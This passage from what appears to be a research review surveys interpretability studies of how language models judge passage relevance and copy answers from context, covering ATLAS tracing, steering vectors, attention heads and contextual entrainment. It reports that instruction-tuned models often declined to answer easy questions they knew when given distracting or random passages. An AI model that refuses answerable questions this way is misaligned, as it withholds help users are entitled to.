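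In the first experiment, holding the MLPs fixed greatly reduced the effect of the object tokens, especially in the middle layers. Attention had a smaller role, mainly in later layers. In the second experiment, both MLPs and attention contributed at the subject and relation tokens in the early layers, and attention became more important in later layers at the object tokens.

The researchers conclude that MLPs help evaluate relevance and that attention later helps extract the answer. The test shows which type of component an effect passes through, but not what the component does with it. For example, an MLP that combines "Iran" and "capital" into a description of the sentence would be just as necessary in a model that never evaluated the passage. Because the researchers averaged over many questions and grouped tokens and layers, the results do not identify a particular head or neuron that could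 serve as a relevance detector.

### Real retrieved passages

Farahani and Johansson repeated the tracing with passages from ATLAS's own retriever. They fetched 20 documents for each question and kept those that mentioned the subject and the object once each. They excluded questions that contained the object or that ATLAS could not answer correctly without a document. They then used one document per question.

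The object tokens again had the largest effects in the first experiment. In the second, the subject tokens again had a clear effect, though results are reported only for noise on the subject, not on the relation. The pattern therefore does not depend on the templates' short, uniform sentences.

Because of the selection, though, every document in this test contained both the subject and the answer. A real retriever also returns documents that name the subject without answering the question, or that contain a plausible answer to a different question. A relevance check would need to reject these documents.

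### Whether MLPs translate between encoder and decoder

Farahani and Johansson argue that the encoder and decoder represent words differently, so something has to convert "Rome" into a form the decoder can output. They propose that the MLPs do this, which would explain why MLPs matter so much at the object tokens. This is a conjecture, since their experiments measure how much the MLPs matter, not what they compute.

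The architecture gives a reason to doubt this. The decoder has positions only for the answer it is writing, so an MLP effect at "Rome" in the passage must come from the encoder. *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering* (2020) explains that the decoder reads the encoder's output only through cross-attention, in which positions in the decoder attend to positions in the encoder. Cross-attention multiplies the encoder's vectors by its own learned matrices before the decoder uses them, and these matrices can convert one representation into another without the MLPs.

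The encoder's MLPs may instead build up the meaning of the object token. They could combine the parts of a long name, add the fact that Rome is a city, or record the token's role in the sentence. Any of these would make the MLPs necessary for copying.

Reusch and Belinkov (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering the Retrieval Process in GenIR Models*, studied encoder-decoder models based on T5, the model family ATLAS also builds on. Unlike ATLAS, these models receive only a question and output the identifier of a document that answers it, so they have to recall the right document from their weights.

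Reusch and Belinkov paired the decoder of one model with encoders from four others, each trained without ten of the documents. The combined models still ranked the correct document first for seven or eight of the ten missing documents. With the original T5 encoder, which had no training on this task, the decoder ranked most correct documents first, although the average rank fell to about 22. The decoder could therefore use the output of an encoder it had not been trained with, though both came from the same original T5.

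In the 24 layers of that decoder, cross-attention contributed most in layers 7 to 17, where it brought in information about the question. MLPs in the last six layers then used this information to raise the score of the correct identifier. If MLPs in this system convert encoder information into an output, they do so in the decoder, after cross-attention. In ATLAS, the effects at the object tokens arise in the encoder, before cross-attention. The comparison is limited because recalling an identifier is a different task from copying a word, but it doesn't support the idea that the encoder needs MLPs to translate information.

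### How similar models choose between passages

Cross-attention is an obvious place for a model to favour relevant passages, because more attention to one passage leaves less for the others. Izacard and colleagues made use of this in one of their four methods for training the retriever. They scored each passage token by

$$\alpha_n \lVert v_n \rVert$$

where α<sub>n</sub> is the attention to token *n* and ‖v<sub>n</sub>‖ is the length of the vector that the decoder reads there. They averaged these scores over heads, layers and tokens, and trained the retriever to prefer passages with high scores. The method assumes that the generator already gives more weight to useful passages.

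Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada (2024) tested this in *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*, using the same design as ATLAS but a smaller T5 model with 12 decoder layers. They called a passage relevant if it contained the answer and a question-answering model could find the answer there. Irrelevant passages were among a search system's top 100 results for the question but did not contain the answer.

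The researchers trained three versions of ATLAS with ten passages per question, of which one, two or three were relevant. They tested all three with three relevant passages among ten, and again with three among 60. If the decoder spread its attention evenly, the relevant passages would receive 30% of its attention in the first test and 5% in the second.

| Relevant passages in training | 3 of 10 relevant: layer 1 | 3 of 10 relevant: layer 9 | 3 of 60 relevant: layer 1 | 3 of 60 relevant: layer 9 |
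|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 31.5% | 47.4% | 5.4% | 11.3% |
| 2 of 10 | 31.9% | 51.9% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| 1 of 10 | 31.0% | 56.3% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

Attention was nearly even across passages in the first layers and began to clearly favour relevant ones at about layer 7. The version trained with the fewest relevant passages was the most selective. In layer 9, in the test with 60 passages, it gave the average relevant passage about five times as much attention as the average irrelevant one, compared with about 2.4 times for the version trained with three relevant passages.

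Selectivity also affected accuracy. When one of the ten passages was relevant, the most selective version answered 69.8% of questions correctly and the least selective answered 53.9%. With three relevant passages, the least selective version did better, at 93.0% compared with 88.6%. Akimoto and colleagues then fixed the ratio of attention between relevant and irrelevant passages, and the differences between the versions shrank. The way the decoder distributes attention therefore partly explains those differences.

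This is better evidence of selection than either ATLAS experiment, because the irrelevant passages were search results for the same question and probably often on topic. But every relevant passage contained the true answer, so the decoder may have attended to these passages because they matched the question or because its weights already favoured that answer. The researchers discarded passages that contained the answer but from which the question-answering model had not extracted it. Those passages could have helped to separate the two explanations. Counterfactual passages would also help, because the model has not learned the false answer as correct.

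The results also suggest that selectivity is learned and depends on the training passages, so a model with the same architecture as ATLAS may behave differently if it was trained mostly on good passages.

Such a model can be trained explicitly to check relevance. *RFiD* (2023) adds a classifier that uses the encoder's state at the first token of each passage to predict whether the passage supports the answer or is spurious. The system turns the prediction into an extra vector and adds it to the encoder's output, where the decoder can use it. The model learns to classify passages and generate answers at the same time. Because the location of the relevance signal is known, an experimenter could change the prediction and see whether copying changes. The ATLAS experiments have not identified a comparable signal.

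### Steering an encoder-decoder model

In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) then looked for a signal they could control directly. One of their models, T5Gemma-2B, has an encoder and a decoder but no retriever.

They placed the same false answer in two kinds of sentences. For a question about the continent of Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, the relevant sentence put the ridge in the Americas. The irrelevant sentence mentioned the Americas as a source of seeds for gardeners. They recorded the model's states at the false answer in 7,642 examples across 27 relations and calculated

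$$v = \text{average state in irrelevant sentences} - \text{average state in relevant sentences}$$

They then added α*v* to the state at the false answer in new passages. A positive α makes the state more like one from an irrelevant sentence, and a negative α more like one from a relevant sentence. Because both kinds of sentences contain the same false answers, *v* should mostly reflect an answer's surroundings, whereas the swap in the first ATLAS experiment reflected its identity.

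Without intervention, a passage that directly stated the false answer almost always stopped the model from giving the true one. With α = 30 in an early layer, T5Gemma gave the true answer to up to 74% of PEQ questions. With α = −3 in a later layer, it copied the false answer from a vague sentence such as "Official logs include the Dublin entry" for up to 39% of them. These prompts put the question before the passage; with the passage first, the figures were 68% and 31%.

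The results where the change caused copying are stronger evidence than those where it prevented copying. Adding 30 times the average difference to a token's state may damage it, so that the model cannot copy the token and has to use its memory. Adding a random vector of the same length would help test this. Damage is a much less likely explanation when a small change makes the model copy something it would otherwise ignore. So the state at a candidate answer seems to contain information that influences copying, as the later effects at the object tokens in ATLAS also suggested.

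It is less certain what this information represents. The relevant sentences name the subject of the question and state the right relation, while the irrelevant ones do neither and are about everyday topics such as cooking or gardening. The vector could therefore reflect the sentence's topic, whether it names the subject, or whether it makes a claim that matches the question. Sentences like "Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634" would help to distinguish these possibilities, because they name the subject but do not answer the question.

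The prompt may also have encouraged the behaviour. In it, the researchers told the models to copy the answer from the passage if it was there and otherwise to use their own knowledge, which in effect asked for a relevance check. Farahani and colleagues note that other prompts might give a different vector. They did not test models trained for retrieval or passages from a real search system.

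## Evidence that language models detect relevance

The prompt in the steering experiments with T5Gemma in effect included an instruction to check relevance. A model has to compare the passage with the question when it is asked outright whether the passage is relevant, but it may not do so when it is given only a passage and a question to answer. We therefore need to consider these two cases separately to find out whether models detect relevance more generally.

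### Asking the model to judge a passage

Liu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for such judgements and traced them with activation patching. They used 100 triples from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with passages that people labelled as relevant. Each triple contains a query, a relevant passage and an unsuitable passage from the top 100 results of BM25, a search method that scores passages by the query words they contain. The unsuitable passages therefore tend to share words with the query, which makes them harder to reject than passages on unrelated subjects.

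The researchers tried two prompts. The single-passage prompt asks whether a document answers the query. The two-passage prompt shows two documents and asks whether the first is more relevant than the second. With two passages, the clean and corrupted inputs contain the same text in a different order. A component at the end of the prompt that only registered which words had occurred would produce much the same output in both runs, so patching it should change little. The single-passage prompt lacks this safeguard because its clean and corrupted inputs contain different text.

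Researchers patched the attention and MLP outputs of each layer at the tokens of the passage, query or instruction, or at the final token. Patching had the largest effects at the passage and query in the early layers, at the instruction in the middle layers, and at the final token from layer 15 onwards. In the two-passage prompt, patching the MLP output in layer 0 had a normalised effect of 0.64 at the passages. In the single-passage prompt, patching the attention output in layer 15 had an effect of 0.35 at the final token.

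Liu and colleagues conclude that the model first extracts information from the passage and the query, then processes it according to the instruction, and finally produces the judgement. Much of this order would appear in any task that depends on an earlier document, because information in a decoder-only model can only move to later positions. The effect in layer 0 is large because the MLP's output there still mostly reflects the word at each position, so inserting its clean output comes close to replacing the passage itself. The peak at layer 15 is more informative because it shows where much of the information reaches the final token, but it doesn't show whether the model has already judged the passage by then.

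Two heads, L15H4 (head 4 in layer 15) and L31H1, had much larger effects at the final token than the rest. When the researchers projected the output of L31H1 onto the vocabulary, "yes" or "no" had the highest score, so this head in the last layer helps produce the answer. The top tokens for L15H4 looked random. The researchers suspect that this head guides later processing and that later layers turn its output into a word.

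### Heads that compare the query with the passage

The query comes after the passage in these prompts, so its tokens are the earliest place where the model can compare the two. Liu and colleagues patched each head's output at those tokens and, in a separate experiment, only the attention from those tokens to the passage. L8H11, L10H1 and L10H2 were among the top heads in both experiments. Across all heads, the two effects correlated at 0.65 when the prompt had one passage and 0.82 when it had two. A head's output at the query therefore seems to depend partly on its attention to the passage.

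They also measured this reading directly. For each token of the query, they took the highest attention that a head gave to any token of the passage, and added these values up:

$$s = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{query}}\ \max_{k\,\in\,\text{passage}} a_{ik}, \qquad S = s_{\text{relevant}} - s_{\text{unsuitable}}$$

Suppose the query has two tokens, and a head's highest attention values are 0.3 and 0.2 for the relevant passage and 0.1 and 0.1 for the unsuitable one. Then *S* = (0.3 + 0.2) − (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.3. Heads L8H11 and L10H2 had high scores, but *S* predicted the effects of heads in general less clearly.

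Even the strongest of these heads had an effect of only about 0.1. Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The query's words are the same in both runs, so the heads' outputs at those words may differ little. Judging relevance may also require knowledge about the subject, which would spread the computation over many components.

Another limitation of the attention experiment is that it could underestimate how much a head contributes, because attention weights refer to positions, not words. When the experimenter inserts the weights recorded on the relevant passage, a head that had attended to the right word there now attends to whatever word is at the same position in the unsuitable passage.

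### Removing the heads

Liu and colleagues tested whether the model needs the heads they had found by replacing the heads' outputs with averages. For the relevance judgements, they averaged each head's output over a relevant and an unsuitable passage for the same query, which removes the difference between the two.

The model then judged 200 examples from MS MARCO and reordered the top 20 search results for queries from another test set, TREC DL19. F1, the score for the judgements, combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true "yes" cases that the model finds. Random guessing scores about 0.5. nDCG@10, the score for the reordering, rates the order of the top ten results and has a maximum of 1.

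| Heads removed | F1, one passage | F1, two passages | nDCG@10, one passage | nDCG@10, two passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 80 random heads | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Top 20 at the passage | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Top 20 at the query | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Top 20 at the instruction | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Top 20 at the final token | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
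| All four selected groups | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Removing all the selected heads, less than 8% of the total, left the model's judgements no better than guessing. The model's reordering of the search results also no longer improved on their original order, which scored 0.51.

Most of the damage came from removing the heads with the largest effects at the final token, where the model produces its answer. Removing the top heads at the passage did almost no damage. Liu and colleagues attribute this to backup, since other components also hold the information about the query and the passage.

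Another possibility is that the heads at the final token mainly help produce the words "yes" and "no". Every task in the table uses these two answers, and a model that can't produce the right one will fail even if it has correctly assessed the passage. In a pilot experiment, the model answered "document A" or "document B" instead. The results were similar in the early layers but differed considerably in the late layers at the final token. Removing the same heads while the model answers yes-or-no questions about something other than relevance would help test this explanation, but the study does not include that control.

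The broad pattern across layers was similar on Natural Questions, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Similar layers also mattered for the one-passage and two-passage prompts, at least for attention outside the passages. Liu and colleagues see this as evidence of a universal mechanism for assessing relevance. The results make a common procedure plausible, but they don't distinguish a general judgement of relevance from the steps that any question about a document would require.

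### Word counts and role descriptions

Some of the components behind a relevance score may simply register repeated words. In the experiment that added "snowfall" to a document, Chen and colleagues studied TAS-B, a search model with 72 attention heads. They used patching to find four heads, one in each of the first four layers, that restored the increase in the document's score. Two of these heads seem to register repetition, because they attend from the added word to its other occurrences. The four heads had a strong effect on the documents most relevant to the query and almost none on the least relevant, so they apparently strengthen an existing match rather than create one.

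Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025) repeated the experiment in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*. They found the same four heads when they added the word at the end of the document. When they added it at the beginning, the effects of all heads were close to zero, and three of the four had the lowest effects. Because the heads' role depends on where the word occurs, they don't provide a general count of query words. TAS-B encodes each document without the query and compares the two afterwards, so its heads can prepare a document for comparison but can't check whether it answers a question.

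A model's relevance judgement can change even when the query and passage stay the same. In *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025) began their prompts by describing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as, for example, a "capable" or an "unreliable" search assistant. On one test set, nDCG@10 ranged from 0.094 to 0.555 depending only on how the negative description was worded.

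They then patched values from a run with a positive role into a run with a negative one. Patching had an effect at the words describing the role in the early layers, at the instruction in the middle layers, and at the final token in later layers. Patching at the query or the passage did almost nothing, although both came after the role and could have absorbed information about it. The strongest single head had an effect of 0.12. The role therefore seems to change how the model acts on its comparison of query and passage, but leave the comparison largely unchanged. This is another reason not to treat a model's "yes" or "no" as a direct measure of what it has detected.

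### Asking only the question

Yeh and Li tested Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B on 200 questions from each of four datasets. They retrieved 20 passages per question and had GPT-5 classify them. They then gave the models a relevant passage, a distracting one or a random one from another question's search results. They recorded the model's internal state at the last token of each prompt and compared it with the state for the same question without a passage.

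Random passages changed this state the most, while relevant ones changed it rather little, even though they bring in useful information. The more the state differed from the one without a passage, the more likely the model was to decline to answer. In the base models, this shift largely disappeared.

The answers show the same contrast between the two kinds of model. The following results are for Gemma3-27B on trivia questions that it could answer unaided:

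| Model | Passage | Correct | Incorrect | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Relevant | 92.4% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| Base | Distracting | 79.5% | 15.8% | 4.7% |
| Base | Random | 89.4% | 6.8% | 3.8% |
| Instruction-tuned | Relevant | 90.4% | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| Instruction-tuned | Distracting | 8.5% | 29.7% | 61.8% |
| Instruction-tuned | Random | 1.7% | 0.7% | 97.6% |

Yeh and Li conclude that models internally detect when a passage is useless, and that instruction tuning makes them much more likely to refuse as a result. The size of the effect varies between models. Given a random passage, the instruction-tuned Llama4-17B still answered 38.7% of its easy trivia questions correctly and declined 58.8%.

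The link between the shift and refusal results partly from how the shift is measured. In the last layer, the state at the final token determines the first token of the answer. That state must therefore differ between a model about to write that the document lacks the information and one about to write a name, whatever caused the refusal. The shift could reflect only the refusal, with no separate signal that the passage is irrelevant.

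The wording of the prompt could also affect the results. The paper includes the prompts for grading answers and classifying passages, but not the instruction that the models received with each question. If the models were told to answer from the document, refusing would be following that instruction. Base models follow instructions less reliably, so this could help explain the gap between the two versions of Gemma. These experiments are therefore weaker evidence that models detect relevance unprompted than they first appear.

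### What the middle layers contain

States in earlier layers are more informative, because the model has not yet determined its first word. Yeh and Li plotted them with principal component analysis, which reduces each state to the few directions along which the states vary most. In Llama4-17B, states for relevant, distracting and random passages overlapped in layer 12, but by layer 23 those for random passages formed a separate group. The states for relevant and distracting passages remained mixed until about layer 35 and did not fully separate even in the last layer.

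This suggests that the model detects a large mismatch in topic well before the output. It is weaker evidence that the model fails to distinguish relevant passages from distracting ones, because a two-dimensional plot can hide a signal in a direction along which the states vary little, even if later layers depend on that signal.

The researchers also trained probes on the states to separate prompts with no passage from prompts with a random passage, with 97% to 100% accuracy. Probes were also highly accurate when the passage was relevant, so they could succeed by detecting the presence of any passage. The states with and without a passage were closer together when the passage was relevant, which agrees with the smaller shift in the plots. The researchers reported no probes comparing relevant passages with distracting ones, although this comparison would best show whether the states reflect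 the presence of an answer and not just the topic.

Refusals give some evidence that language models detect relevance. The instruction-tuned Gemma declined to answer 61.8% of the easy questions when given a distracting passage, compared with 3.1% when given a relevant one. Both kinds of passage resemble the question in meaning, so the difference is unlikely to depend on topic alone. However, the model could produce this difference without a relevance check that controls copying. It could look for something to copy, find no suitable candidate and then decline.

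Gemma's tendency to refuse seems to depend on whether the context as a whole provides an answer, not on each irrelevant passage separately. When Yeh and Li combined one relevant passage with three random ones, Gemma still answered 87.7% of the easy trivia questions correctly, and its state stayed close to its state with the relevant passage alone. A copying head could produce this result by attending to the best match, even if no component labels the other three passages as irrelevant.

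Yeh and Li take the small shift from relevant passages as a sign that these passages mainly confirm the model's parametric knowledge. They think later layers favour that knowledge and weaken the influence of the retrieved text. This does not fit well with the results on hard questions, which the model had failed to answer without a passage. With a relevant passage, the instruction-tuned Gemma answered 65.2% of the hard trivia questions correctly, so the text must have contributed a lot. A slight change in the model's state may be enough to favour one name over another, in which case the size of the shift is a poor measure of how much a passage contributes.

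Yeh and Li did not change any internal state during these experiments, so their evidence is correlational. It can't show whether the signals in the middle layers affect what the model copies.

### Heads that attend to the relevant passage

An attention head could favour a relevant passage simply because its query vector matches that passage best. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that favour relevant passages in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*. Each prompt contained 20 passages that a search system had matched to the question, only one of which contained the answer. They measured the share of each head's attention that went to this passage while the model wrote its response, and they call the heads with the highest shares contextual heads.

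Few of the model's 672 attention heads strongly preferred the passage containing the answer. The top head put 20.9% of its attention on that passage and 51.6% on the other 19 combined, or about 2.7% each. Only one other head put more than 20% on the passage with the answer. All the passages came from a search for the same question, so this preference probably reflects more than a passage's topic.

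The preference was stronger when the model answered correctly. The top head then gave 29.0% of its attention to the passage with the answer and 12.5% to the most-attended of the others. When the model answered incorrectly, the figures were 10.6% and 20.2%. (These incorrect cases include only questions that the model could answer from the right passage alone.)

These figures do not show whether attention led the model to the answer. The researchers measured attention while the model was writing, and a head that copies the answer has to attend to the text that contains it. Still, only five of the top 20 contextual heads were also among the top 20 retrieval heads, so literal copying doesn't explain most of them.

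To test the effect of attention, Zhu and colleagues changed how much of it the heads gave to the correct passage. If π is a head's total attention to that passage, the intervention changes it to

$$\pi' = \pi^{\tau}$$

and rescales the other weights so that they still add up to 1. A value of τ below 1 increases attention. With τ = 0.1, a head that gave the passage 20% of its attention would now give it about 85%.

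Applying τ = 0.1 to the top 20 contextual heads raised accuracy from 59% to 91.6%, above the 84.7% the model achieved when it received only the correct passage. Strongly reducing attention lowered accuracy to 32.0%, close to the 27.6% without the correct passage. A milder increase in fewer than 20 random heads improved accuracy by less than 0.3 points.

The contextual heads therefore strongly influence which passage the model uses to answer. But the experimenters in effect supplied the signal for which passage was relevant, so the experiment does not test whether the model can produce that signal itself.

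### Steering without labels

Zhu and colleagues next tried to increase attention to relevant passages without labelling them. For each contextual head, they trained two vectors, *d*<sub>Q</sub> and *d*<sub>K</sub>, which they call focus directions. They added a multiple α of these vectors to the head's queries and keys. Leaving out the division by the square root of the head's size, the attention score becomes

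$$(q + \alpha d_Q)\cdot(k + \alpha d_K) = q\cdot k + \alpha\, q\cdot d_K + \alpha\, d_Q\cdot k + \alpha^2\, d_Q\cdot d_K$$

With α = 0.3 in the top 20 heads, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 67.1%. With α = 1, it fell to 45.8%, because the heads also attended more to wrong passages. The best gain was much smaller than the gain with labels, although the researchers caution that the two are not directly comparable. Some of the other passages may also contain a reasonable answer.

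Only the original term in the formula, *q* · *k*, combines the query *q* with the key *k*, so the three terms that the intervention adds do not compare the question with the passage. That comparison has to come from the original term or from changes that the intervention causes in other heads. The focus directions therefore seem to strengthen a preference that the contextual heads already have.

The training texts contained only the relevant passage, so the vectors could not learn to distinguish it from irrelevant ones. They could still learn to move unused attention away from the first tokens of the input, and most of the extra attention in the tests came from those tokens. Attention to irrelevant passages did not fall and sometimes rose slightly.

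On the long-context benchmark HELMET, the gains were inconsistent. Applying α = 0.2 to ten heads raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on retrieval-augmented question answering with 32,000 tokens from 57.7 to 58.8, but lowered that of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 63.0 to 62.1. Zhu and colleagues report that positive or negative values of α improved 34 of 48 category results. Since they tried four settings and counted improvements from either sign of α, some of these gains could be due to chance.

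### Using one group of heads to guide the others

*DySCO* relies on query-focused retrieval heads, which do not have to copy the exact token that the model generates. Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected these heads for their attention to relevant text on Natural Questions. The same heads were useful in *DySCO* on very different tasks, which suggests a fairly general tendency to attend to text that helps with the current step.

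*DySCO* first tested the query-focused heads on a task in which a model follows a path through a list of connections. At each step, the model must find the one connection that starts at its current location. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy at a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the query-focused heads still ranked the right connection among the top 5% by attention, but the amount of attention they gave it fell sharply.

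The model therefore had a usable signal in many cases where its answer was wrong. The relevant connection may have received more attention than most others but too little to determine the output. This is evidence that a model can detect useful text without using it, although matching a location to an entry in a list is much simpler than judging a retrieved passage.

*DySCO* then used these heads to guide the rest of the model. For each new token, the method works as follows:

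1. It runs the model up to the middle layers and averages the attention of the query-focused heads. It combines this average with those from previous steps to give every earlier token a relevance score.
2. It selects the highest-scoring tokens that together account for at least 95% or 97.5% of the total score, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens.
3. It adds log β to the attention scores of these tokens in every head, where β is greater than 1, and runs the whole model to produce the next token.

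Adding log β to the selected tokens' scores before the softmax multiplies their weights by β, and the softmax then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. If the selected tokens had 20% of a head's attention and β were 2, their share would become 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or 33%.

The method improved Qwen3-8B on the path task and on LongBench v2, a set of questions that require reasoning over long documents. Two controls tested the choice of heads and the need to select new tokens at each step:

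| Method | Path task, 16,000 tokens | LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 19 | 43.4 |
| DySCO | 33 | 51.2 |
| DySCO with random heads | 20 | 47.0 |
| DySCO with the same selected tokens at every step | 23 | 47.5 |

On the path task, almost all of DySCO's gain depended on using the query-focused heads. On LongBench v2, random heads produced nearly half of the gain. On HotpotQA, which is closer to ordinary retrieval-augmented question answering, DySCO raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 46 to 52. Sharpening the attention of all heads, without selecting any tokens, raised it to 51, so the signal from the query-focused heads added little there.

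Where DySCO helped more than its controls did, the query-focused heads held information that the rest of the model was not fully using. This does not show that these heads guide the other heads in an unmodified model, because DySCO itself adds the link between them.

### From judging to copying

The studies cited here do not show that the signal a model uses to judge relevance also controls what it copies. Farahani and Johansson assume this connection in their account of ATLAS but do not demonstrate it. A direct test would have the same model judge whether passages are relevant and answer questions from them.

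Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be a good model for testing whether relevance detection affects copying, because Liu and colleagues have identified heads that matter when it judges relevance, and other researchers have located its induction heads. An experimenter could remove heads L8H11, L10H1 and L10H2 while the model answers "What is the capital of Sweden?" with a passage that calls Milan the capital of Italy. If these heads help block copying from irrelevant text, the logit of "Milan" should rise. With a passage that calls Milan the capital of Sweden, removing them might reduce copying, because they could no longer detect the match.

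The experimenter would also have to check that the model can still copy random text, since a general loss of copying would have nothing to do with relevance. Path patching from L8H11 to the query of a copying head could then show whether the relevance judgement changes where that head attends. If removing the first three heads had no effect, the result would be harder to interpret, because other heads might take over. It would therefore make sense to also patch larger groups of heads and to compare prompts with and without an instruction to ignore irrelevant passages.

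## Copying from irrelevant text

Language models make a token more probable merely because it appeared earlier in the prompt, so a relevance check does not control all copying. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this effect contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They put words such as "Promotion" before questions such as "What color are mangoes on the inside?" and found that language models gave these words higher logits.

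### How much a word gains

Niu and colleagues used facts from 15 relations, such as a country's capital or a fruit's colour, and tested five models from the GPT-2 and Llama families. These are the average results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Text before the question | Example | Logit of the distracting word without the text | With the text | Change in the correct answer's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | "On the inside, bananas are white." | 8.94 | 13.02 | +0.75 |
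| Irrelevant | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | 3.05 | 7.96 | −1.23 |
| Random | "Promotion" | 3.19 | 7.19 | −1.17 |

Each kind of text raised the logit of its word by 4 to 5 points, but the word still rarely became the answer. A random word's probability rose about tenfold, from 0.03% to only 0.35%.

Pure competition predicts rises of similar size whatever the text is about. But even the related text was about a different subject (bananas, not mangoes), so the experiment doesn't show how these rises compare with copying from a passage that answers the question. The rises were also less similar in other models, such as GPT-2 XL, where a random word gained 1.4 points and a word in an irrelevant statement gained 4.6.

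The random words are the best evidence that this copying needs no cue. An induction head makes a word more likely when the text that came before it appears again, but the question does not end with any text that came before "Promotion".

False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. Before a question about Greece's continent, "Japan is in Africa" raised the logit of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the logit of "Asia". Unlike most counterfactual passages in retrieval research, the false statement is not about the subject of the question. The two statements are equally irrelevant to Greece, so relevance can't explain the difference. Meaning does affect how strongly the model copies, but a check that filters out unreliable text would make the model copy less from false statements.

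### Whole sentences and larger models

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the measurement to whole sentences in 26 models. They put a sentence *c*, such as "Paris is part of France", before a question *q*, such as "Which country is Tokyo in?". They then calculated how much more probable the same sentence became as an answer:

$$\text{entrainment} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log P(c_i \mid c, q, c_{<i}) - \log P(c_i \mid q, c_{<i})\right]$$

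Here *n* is the number of tokens in the sentence, and *c*<sub>&lt;*i*</sub> stands for the tokens before token *i*. The sentence became more probable even when it was false, as in "Tokyo is part of France".

This measure includes ordinary induction. To score "France", the experimenter gives the model "Paris is part of" as the start of the answer, and these words match the sentence in the prompt. Results with whole sentences are therefore weaker evidence than results with random words that the model copies without a cue.

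Liu and Chu found that entrainment weakens as models get larger. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested the Cerebras-GPT and Pythia families, whose largest models have about 13 billion parameters. The largest models resisted false claims four times as well as the smallest but were twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens. The two papers' results are consistent because Liu and Chu used only meaningful sentences, not arbitrary tokens.

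*Better and Worse with Scale* interprets the opposite trends as a sign that filtering by meaning and mechanical copying are distinct behaviours. This pattern would fit a partial relevance check that improves with model size but doesn't cover meaningless text. However, two trends in a model's outputs do not show that separate components produce them.

### A trainable mask for finding heads

Niu and colleagues then looked for attention heads that cause entrainment. They searched for a whole set of heads, because testing heads one by one ignores how they interact. Their method gives each head a switch and trains the switches, while the model's own weights stay fixed:

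1. Each head *i* receives a trainable number *l<sub>i</sub>*.
2. At each training step, the method adds random noise *g<sub>i</sub>* to this number and sets the head's output to zero if the sum is positive.
3. The model answers a question preceded by distracting text, and the method calculates a loss from the logits.
4. Gradient descent adjusts every *l<sub>i</sub>* to lower the loss.

An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the last step calculates the adjustment from a smooth version of the switch:

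$$s_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(l_i + g_i)/\tau}}$$

The constant τ sets how sharply *s<sub>i</sub>* changes from 0 to 1. With the kind of noise they used, the probability of switching off a head is σ(*l<sub>i</sub>*), where σ is the same S-shaped function without the noise or τ. At *l<sub>i</sub>* = −2, for example, the method switches the head off in about 12% of training steps. The loss is

$$\text{loss} = \text{logit(distracting)} - \text{logit(correct)} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(l_i)$$

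where *N* is the number of heads. The last term penalises switching off many heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, λ was 1 and *N* was 1,024, so switching off one more head cost only about 0.001 logits. The search could therefore select heads with very small effects, although the researchers also favoured small sets when they chose among the training results. The loss also rewards raising the correct answer's logit, so a selected head need not copy anything.

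### What happened without the entrainment heads

For questions about capitals, the search selected 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. Niu and colleagues call them entrainment heads. On test questions, the distracting text named the capital of another country, and the averages were:

| Heads | Distracting text | Logit of the correct answer | Logit of the distracting word | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
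| All on | No | 19.51 | 8.75 | 10.76 |
| All on | Yes | 20.68 | 12.99 | 7.69 |
| 36 off | No | 19.49 | 7.87 | 11.62 |
| 36 off | Yes | 21.21 | 8.01 | 13.20 |

The text raised the distracting word's logit by 4.24 in the intact model, but by only 0.14 with the 36 heads switched off. Switching off these heads therefore stopped the model from copying the other capital. The text still raised the correct answer's logit, probably because it also served as an example of the task.

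The number of heads varied by relation, from 30 (2.9%) for a country's language to 110 (10.7%) for the company behind a product.

Switching off the 36 heads had little effect on some other abilities. The model lost at most about three percentage points on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation with examples in the prompt. Its average score on ten MMLU subjects fell from 56.3% to 55.5%.

The effect on recalling facts is less clear. When only the model's top token was counted, accuracy at naming a landmark's country fell from 72% to 54.5%, while accuracy at naming a country's language rose from 37% to 60.3%. Niu and colleagues consider this measure unstable because some questions have several correct answers, so they prefer to count an answer as correct if it is among the top three or top ten tokens. After removal, however, their reported top-three accuracy equals their top-ten accuracy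 for all 15 relations, which is unlikely and may be an error.

None of these tests required the model to copy an answer from a relevant passage, so they don't show whether the 36 heads are also needed for useful copying.

### Whether the heads are specific to one relation

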